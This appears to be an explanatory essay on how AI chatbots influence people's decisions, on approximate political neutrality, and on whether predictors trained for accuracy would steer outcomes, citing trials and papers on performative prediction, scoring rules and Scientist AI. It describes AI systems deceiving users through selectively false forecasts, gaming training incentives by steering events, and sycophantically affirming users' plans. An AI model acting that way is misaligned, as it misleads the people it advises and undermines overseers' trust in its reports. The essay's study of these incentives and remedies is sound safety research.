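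In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied 1,463 California voters before the state's referendums in November 2024. Half could question a chatbot that drew only on the official voter guide, which was meant to be impartial, and half could read the guide itself. The chatbot improved people's accuracy on detailed questions by 18% and roughly halved how often they were very confident of a wrong answer. A week later, without either source, the two groups did equally well. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether or how people said they had voted.

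Since everybody in this trial had access to the same official information, the result suggests only that the chatbot moved votes no more than the guide did. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial with a different baseline, in which some of 2,474 voters in California and Texas used a nonpartisan AI guide and the others used whatever source they preferred. People with the AI guide chose candidates who better matched their own policy preferences. A guide that does this changes some people's choices, so it is not decision-neutral, though those voters would presumably welcome the change.

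An advisor can also make a recommendation without measurably changing what people decide. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors. ChatGPT suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, and participants rated its advice as much more convincing than the human advice. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

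This null result leaves room for a moderate effect, since the data are compatible with ChatGPT having reduced donations by about £10 or raised them by £1. The effect also depends on what the model is instructed to do. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told an AI to raise money for Save the Children, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

### One advisor with a billion users

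Many of these effects are too small to matter much to any one person. But OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and by its own estimate about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week.

Suppose 100 million people ask one chatbot about the heart pill, and its wording leads one in every 200 to refuse it when they would otherwise have taken it. On the figures given earlier, those 500,000 people would have 15,000 more heart attacks over ten years and 10,000 fewer cases of muscle pain.

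Suppose the same people instead ask 100,000 doctors, each with 1,000 patients. Every doctor's wording also changes the decision of one patient in 200, but half the doctors, at random, lean towards the pill and half lean against it. The doctors change 500,000 decisions in all, as many as the chatbot, whose influence all goes in one direction. Because the doctors' leanings mostly cancel out, the total number of people on the pill would rarely change by more than about 3,000.

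An effect of this size would also be very hard to detect. If about half of people take the pill, a trial would need over 300,000 participants, twice as many as took part on the car-sales website, for an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a percentage point. The null results described above therefore can't rule out influence that would matter when added up across many people.

The calculation assumes that the chatbot leans the same way with everyone, but real chatbots adapt to each user. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the £97, it gave all of it to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it suggested giving an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisors did. The researchers conclude that it accommodated each user's point of view, which would weaken any leaning its advice had across users.

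Accommodating users can still influence them all in the same way. ChatGPT affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. An advisor that reassures almost everyone makes people more likely to act on their first idea, whatever it is. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns of a different problem, "manufactured consensus", and notes that most of the larger models lean slightly to the political left. If so, people who switch from one popular chatbot to another may not get an independent opinion.

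This half-point shift can happen without any change to the chatbot's outputs, unlike the shifts that performative power measures. It could come from a habit of wording that nobody at the company has noticed.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Since a revision in October 2026, it has been organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. On political topics, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, written about an earlier version, encourages thoughtful answers to sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

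Anthropic uses *Claude's constitution* to train its model Claude and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Under the constitution, it is deceptive to deliberately create a false impression through true statements or selective framing, and Claude should give balanced information and use neutral wording on contested political questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to these ideals.

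These policies mainly address deliberate slanting. They don't guarantee that answers will leave people's decisions unchanged, and such a guarantee would be odd, because someone deciding whether to take a pill wants information that could change her mind. Cases are harder when an answer is honest and no one meant to push the reader, but the emphasis still favours one choice. A rule about intentions can't determine which of the two answers about the pill is better.

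Developers can test for some unintended slants. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude for "political even-handedness", which means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. The company measures this by comparing responses to paired requests. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Anthropic's own automated grader with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A model's even-handedness score therefore depends partly on whether the grader accepts such a response as a fair answer.

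### Can neutrality be approximate?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no AI system can be completely neutral, meaning that it favours no political viewpoint over another. A moderate position is still a position, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Human choices about training data and feedback also affect what a model produces. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and intentions are hard to observe.

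"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and proposes eight ways for developers to approximate it.

| Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Can withhold information people need, such as their rights |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering the question | Can frustrate users or suggest an answer anyway |
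| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | Leaves no room for individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching the user's own leanings | Can reinforce them |
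| System transparency | Publishing a model's known biases | Leaves the biases in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different biases | Most current models lean the same way |

A model can influence people even when it avoids their question. Suppose someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that schools currently get 30%. Fisher and colleagues note that people may take this fact as an endorsement of 30%.

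On transparency, Fisher and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that biased models can sway even people who know about the bias. Newer experiments suggest that warnings at least reduce the effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants in total, that tested a warning that models may present information selectively. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT persuaded Americans less after a warning that its training data favoured the other party. But in that experiment, which had 2,144 participants, ChatGPT was arguing against people's misconceptions and for the consensus among mainstream economists. As with the label on the car-sales website, a warning meant to help people judge an answer had another effect, which was to make them less likely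 to accept information that was probably right.

Reflective neutrality is the weakest of the eight proposals. A model that agrees with each user favours no party overall, but it gives everyone more confidence in what they already think. That may be acceptable for someone choosing a candidate who shares her values, but it is much less acceptable for someone who is mistaken about a medicine.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how models respond to political questions. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of opinion questions, while R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side on about 21%. However, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the responses, including its own, and they decided which technique was appropriate for each kind of question. Human reviewers checked 15 responses from each set and reached 75% agreement.

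The claim that nobody can verify neutrality seems too strong where consequences are concerned. No one can trace what a single answer does to a single voter, but a trial can estimate its average effect against a stated baseline, as the California study did with the official guide. Researchers still have to choose the baseline. California has an obvious one, because the state publishes an impartial analysis of every referendum along with arguments from both sides, but no such document exists for most of the questions people ask chatbots.

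## Would an AI trained to predict accurately steer what it predicts?

That depends mainly on how the AI's developers score it. Influencing people does not improve its score if its forecasts are compared only with past records. But it can if the AI is scored on events that its forecasts helped bring about, and some training methods then favour models that influence people.

A predictor steers, in the sense used here, when it chooses an answer because of what the answer will bring about, such as a crowd that is easier to predict. A station clock affects people without steering them, since it makes late passengers run but would show the same time if the platform were empty. The app that forecast traffic on the bridge is a less obvious case, because the company running it had to allow for commuters' reactions, but it did so only to make the forecast accurate. A training process that keeps whichever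 models score best can produce a predictor that steers, even if no engineer has thought of the possibility.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored this worry in a 2019 short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". A company builds a machine that answers questions about the future and learns from its errors. An intern objects that several answers might each come true if the machine gave them, so it will have to choose among them somehow. Other characters offer competing theories of what the machine will do, and the story doesn't settle which is right.

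In a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that an ordinary learning algorithm wouldn't look for self-fulfilling answers. He compared it with a stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst might realise that his column will make the price fall, and look for something to write that will still be true after investors have read it. A model that simply turns data into forecasts doesn't take this extra step unless its design or training makes it do so.

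In the comments, Lukas Finnveden accepted this for a model that learns from a fixed set of past cases. He disagreed about a model that forecasts real events and then adjusts according to what happens, because that training favours models whose answers come true, whether or not the answers helped cause the outcome.

Forecasts can also drift towards self-fulfilment when the machine isn't rewarded for influencing people. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, gave a mathematical example, which we can restate using a man who drinks either tea or coffee. If the machine predicts tea, he has tea 99% of the time. If it predicts coffee, he always has coffee. The machine assumes that its predictions have no influence, and it predicts each drink as often as it estimates he chooses it. Suppose it starts by predicting coffee half the time. He then drinks coffee on 50.5% of days, so the machine predicts coffee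 slightly more often, and this continues until it predicts coffee every day. This is drift rather than steering, as with the bank that kept retraining its model on loans it had priced. The machine hasn't selected any forecast for its effect, so removing the incentive to steer wouldn't prevent the drift.

### Which training methods reward influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested several training methods. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve a model's score, and "revealed" if the training method would teach the model that behaviour, given enough time and capacity. An incentive can be present but hidden. For example, a news site could predict clicks more accurately if it drove away readers with unusual tastes, but an algorithm that learns only from the current click is not rewarded for changing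 the future audience.

In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best honest forecast for each is zero. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round, which makes it trivial to predict. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A model that always forecasts zero has an average total squared error of 2 per round. A model that always forecasts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but eliminates its error on the first, so its total is about 1.25.

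Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each error, passed the test because it reduces error only in the current round. Population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often failed. A copy that happens to forecast above 0.5 gets easier numbers to predict, so it scores better and is more likely to be copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

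In a second test, a model could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithms to count only the current round, so a model that behaved as intended would decline the trade. Population-based training again produced models that accepted it. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, did the same in three of five runs, even though it used no population of copies. The apparent reason is that a model's current choice tends to match its previous one, so the algorithm credited the current choice with a benefit that came from the previous one.

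One remedy is to rotate the copies through separate environments, so that when one copy influences its environment, another gets the benefit. This brought behaviour in both tests close to normal under most settings. It didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made click predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further than ordinary training did. The simulation assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic. The extra change in interests appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak models may pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

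| How developers score the model | Can influencing events improve its score? |
|---|---|
| Against records that already exist | No |
| By retraining it on each new round of outcomes | Not within a round, though its forecasts can drift |
| By keeping the versions that did best after release | Yes |
| By rewarding it for what happens after its answer | Yes |

Current language models combine methods from this table. Developers first train them to predict existing text, which the model's output can't change. Many developers then use human feedback. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rewards outputs for their effect on the people who evaluate them. The resulting incentive is to win approval, which is different from an incentive to make events predictable.

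The "No" in the first row means only that training doesn't reward influence, so a model could still steer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways this could happen. First, a model might have learned to search for whichever answer will score best. On old records that is always the most accurate answer, but after release it might be an answer that changes the outcome. Second, selection can happen outside training, for instance if customers keep buying from the company whose forecasts have the best record. Third, a model might carry habits learned from historical data into situations where it has influence. Finally, developers might one day build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent.

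### When the best score goes to an inaccurate forecast

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error is one example. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%.

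Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this guarantee fails when forecasts affect outcomes. For any strictly proper rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast would be accurate but a different forecast has a better expected score. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, setting aside forecasts of 0% or 100%.

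The reason is the same as in the loan example, where an inaccurate forecast could have a lower error if it made the outcome easier to predict. Suppose a forecast of 70% would be accurate, and each additional point in the forecast raises the event's true chance by a quarter of a point. If the predictor forecasts 72%, the true chance becomes 70.5%. The gap of 1.5 points adds 0.000225 to the expected loss, but the event has become more predictable, which subtracts 0.002025, nine times as much. Small exaggerations add little to the loss because the penalty depends on the square of the gap. The predictor gets its best score by forecasting 80%, which makes the true chance 72.5%.

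Hudson describes a case with more serious consequences. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is accurate, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care, which leaves the risk at 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected squared error, 0.13, but patients then don't get extra care, and 90 of every 100 die. With a forecast just above 70%, they would get extra care and 70 of those 90 would survive, but the expected squared error would be about 0.41.

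Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to see how large the errors might be. In 948 cases with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The simulations used simple mathematical worlds, so this figure is only a rough guide to real forecasts.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as the designer likes, given a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But these rules are impractical when the designer wants high accuracy, because the stakes vary enormously with the probability forecast. An expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds, but only a few cents near one half. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022)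 gives a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in one model of yes-or-no forecasts that affect events. If there are three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee a forecast as close to accuracy as the designer likes. And where several forecasts would each come true if made, a rule can still reward one more than another.

### A lie that nobody tests

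An AI advisor can have an even simpler reason to mislead. Suppose a user must choose between action A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and action B, which succeeds 10% of the time. The user asks the advisor for each action's chance of success, takes the action with the higher forecast, and scores only that forecast, by squared error.

If the predictor reports its true probabilities, the user takes A, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it instead reports 0% for A and 10% for B, the user takes B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The false report cuts the predictor's expected loss by more than half and reduces the user's chance of success from 60% to 10%.

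The false forecast is for A, which the user never tries. The forecast for B is accurate, so anyone comparing the scored forecasts with results would find the predictor perfectly calibrated. The predictor also hasn't recommended anything. Overstating B would score much worse, because the user would test that forecast. For example, a forecast of 61% for B would have an expected loss of about 0.35.

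The incentive exists because failure at B is easier to predict than success at A. If A succeeded 95% of the time, an honest prediction would have an expected loss of 0.0475, and the lie would no longer reduce it. So a predictor with this incentive would tend to push people towards options that are almost certain to succeed or fail, and away from good options with uncertain results.

The example adapts a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm. They proved that if a user always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can ensure that a single predictor leads the user to the best action.

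### Changing what the lie costs

The following table gives the predictor's expected loss in the advice case under several remedies.

| What determines the loss | Honest forecasts | 0% for A and 10% for B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error for the chosen action | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The same, minus unavoidable error | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice of action, with weighted scores | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Comparison with an honest rival | 0 | 0.36 |
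| Only cases where the user didn't see the forecasts | 0.165 | 0.345 |

The forecasts for A and B are already conditional, so a correct answer exists, but that doesn't give the predictor an incentive to report it. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't ensure correct conditional forecasts in general, even when the forecasts affect the outcome only through the action taken.

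One of their solutions removes the reward for choosing easy questions. If 100 users take the same action, a fraction *p̂* of them succeed and the forecast was *f*, the predictor's loss is

(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/99.

The second term corrects for luck in the sample, so an accurate forecast has an average loss of zero however unpredictable the action is. The method needs several comparable cases for each action, and it doesn't fully solve the advice problem. As the table shows, the lie about A no longer lowers the predictor's loss, but it doesn't raise it either, so training doesn't favor telling the truth over lying.

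Their other solution rewards the predictor mainly for the user's success. The predictor might get 1 point if the user succeeds, plus up to 0.4 points for accuracy. In the advice case, an honest prediction then scores 0.904 points on average, and the lie scores 0.464. This works if the user knows that the two actions' success rates differ by more than 0.4, since otherwise the accuracy bonus could outweigh the difference in success. The user must also be able to specify what counts as success. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that an outcome may change what the user wants or how the user reports it. The predictor also has an explicit incentive to influence the user's choice, which is a drawback if the aim is a predictor that only describes.

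Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed a different method in 2011, in which the user sometimes acts at random. Suppose the user takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The lie would still have a lower average loss (0.141) than honesty (0.225), so the user must also divide each loss by the probability of the action taken. A loss on the rarer action then counts nine times as much as one on the more common action. This makes both forecasts matter equally, and honesty has the lower average loss.

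The drawback is that one user in ten takes the worse action, which lowers the overall success rate from 60% to 55%. That might be acceptable when choosing a website's layout but not a cancer treatment. The user could reduce the chance of taking the worse action to one in a thousand, but then the predictor would rarely be penalized and would need far more data to learn from the penalty. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

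### Two predictors in competition

Hudson proposes asking two predictors and scoring each by how much better it does than the other. An easy question then gives neither an advantage, because it reduces both their losses equally.

In the simplest version, the user takes the action with the highest forecast from either predictor. Suppose one predictor reports 0% for A and the other accurately reports 60%. The user takes A, and the first predictor's expected loss is 0.36 higher than the second's. If both report 0% for A, the user takes B and they tie, but either could make its expected loss 0.36 lower than the other's by reporting 60% for A instead. Similarly, if one predictor overstates B at 90% and the other accurately reports 10%, the user takes B and the first predictor's expected loss is 0.64 higher.

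Hudson proves that whenever neither predictor can raise its score by changing its forecasts, the user takes the best action and both forecasts for that action are accurate. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong. The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities and each tries only to maximize its own score. Among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only this kind of competition guarantees that result, so developers are unlikely to choose it by accident.

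The user also has to describe the options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for predictions about several restaurants but doesn't specify what she would order. A low forecast of her enjoyment might lead her to choose a cheap dish, so the forecast could still be partly self-fulfilling. Describing the options in more detail reduces this problem, and Hudson shows that the user can search a very long list of options efficiently.

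Hudson tested the idea on small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately using training that rewarded the models for influencing the simulated user's choice. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions the user took but much less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy rose on both measures and the user did better. Competition also removed steering that models had already learned. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, competition removed it faster than training that only stopped rewarding influence.

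### Forecasts for a world that doesn't read them

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle" in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. On a small, random share of occasions, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened. Only those occasions count towards the oracle's score, so it scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

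In the advice case, the system might hide the forecasts from one user in a hundred. If half of those users choose A and half choose B, the oracle has to be accurate about both. But if nobody would choose A without advice, the oracle's forecast for A remains untested.

The method has an advantage in the intensive care unit. Suppose staff give no extra care without a forecast. The oracle then predicts a 90% risk of death, the hospital responds with extra care, and only 20% of patients die. The forecast correctly describes what would have happened without it, even though it doesn't match the result. The same property is a disadvantage for the new tunnel. The oracle would predict that 80% of commuters will take the bridge, but publishing that number would reduce the share to 42%. Another kind of forecast would be better for someone who wants to know how crowded the bridge will be.

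The method also depends on keeping the hidden answers secret. If a technician reads one and acts on it, the oracle's influence can affect its score again. And the occasions when answers are hidden must resemble the others, which is hard to arrange for a unique event such as a war or a new technology.

### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced Scientist AI, a design whose central component is a predictor with no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 follow-up distinguishes predicting consequences from being selected for them. The predictor may answer questions about what its own forecasts will cause, but developers may not reward it, adjust it or choose between versions of it because of those effects. It learns from a fixed set of data, and observations made after its release can be used only in a later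 round of training.

The design also separates facts from statements. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the training data record that the website said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This separation is meant to stop the predictor from adopting the goals and biases of the people whose writing it learns from.

An example in the paper shows how a predictor could steer without being inaccurate. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could forecast a 75% chance of moving right whenever the marker was to the left of position 5, and a 25% chance whenever it was to the right. Each forecast would be correct, and the marker would drift toward 5 and stay near it.

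Bengio and colleagues require training to treat futures alike if the evidence gives no reason to distinguish them. Here, left and right are mirror images, so a predictor with this symmetry would have to match any pull to the right at position 3 with an equal pull to the left at position −3. It couldn't drive the marker towards 5 from both sides, but it could still drive it towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They admit that the symmetry of the training process is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

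Their safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. That chance is at most the largest share of dangerous models among randomly initialised models with similar overall error, times the most that training could multiply that share by. They argue that the initial share should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of models made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

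The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration is least convincing in the case that worries people most, because a model that had acquired a goal could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues recognise this possibility, and reply that training is unlikely to produce such a model without a reward for the outcome. That is plausible, but neither number in the theorem can currently be calculated in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors that interact.

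### Tests so far

Krueger and colleagues trained small learners in simple simulated worlds, Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best forecasts mathematically, Hudson used a toy environment, and Boeken and colleagues used synthetic data. None of them tested a current large language model. The results show that the incentives exist and that some algorithms respond to them, but not how often a commercial chatbot misleads people in order to make its forecasts come true.

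Scientist AI is further from being tested, because the 2026 paper sets out requirements for separating facts from statements but doesn't supply a finished algorithm, and the proposed predictor wouldn't start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues do suggest retraining an existing model with their method and comparing its safety and accuracy with other models'. Developers could also test the advice case on a current model by training it on many such choices, scoring only its forecasts for chosen actions, and then checking its forecasts for the actions nobody took.

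### Honest forecasts still change decisions

Even if one of these remedies worked perfectly, the predictor's answers would still affect what people do. Suppose 100 users face the choice between A and B, and without forecasts they would toss a coin. Fifty would take each action, and 35 of the 100 would succeed. Honest forecasts move 50 people from B to A, and 60 succeed. The lie moves 50 people from A to B, and 10 succeed. Both change 50 decisions, so a test that only counted changed decisions couldn't distinguish the honest predictor from the dishonest one.

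The remedies therefore give users a reason to trust a forecast, but they don't make it decision-neutral. The Scientist AI design still selects some outputs for their effects, but it does so outside the predictor. When several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect. It might publish the forecast of a calm day at the bank rather than the equally accurate forecast of a run. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar check on an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and other software compares them with safety limits before allowing the installation.

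Somebody has to choose those limits and decide which outcomes count as harmful. The software that checks forecasts also needs a baseline. Bengio and colleagues use withholding the forecast as the baseline and treat it as the cautious option. They acknowledge that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis. The intensive care unit is one such case, because 90 of every 100 patients die if the staff don't see the forecast of 90%, and 20 die if they do.
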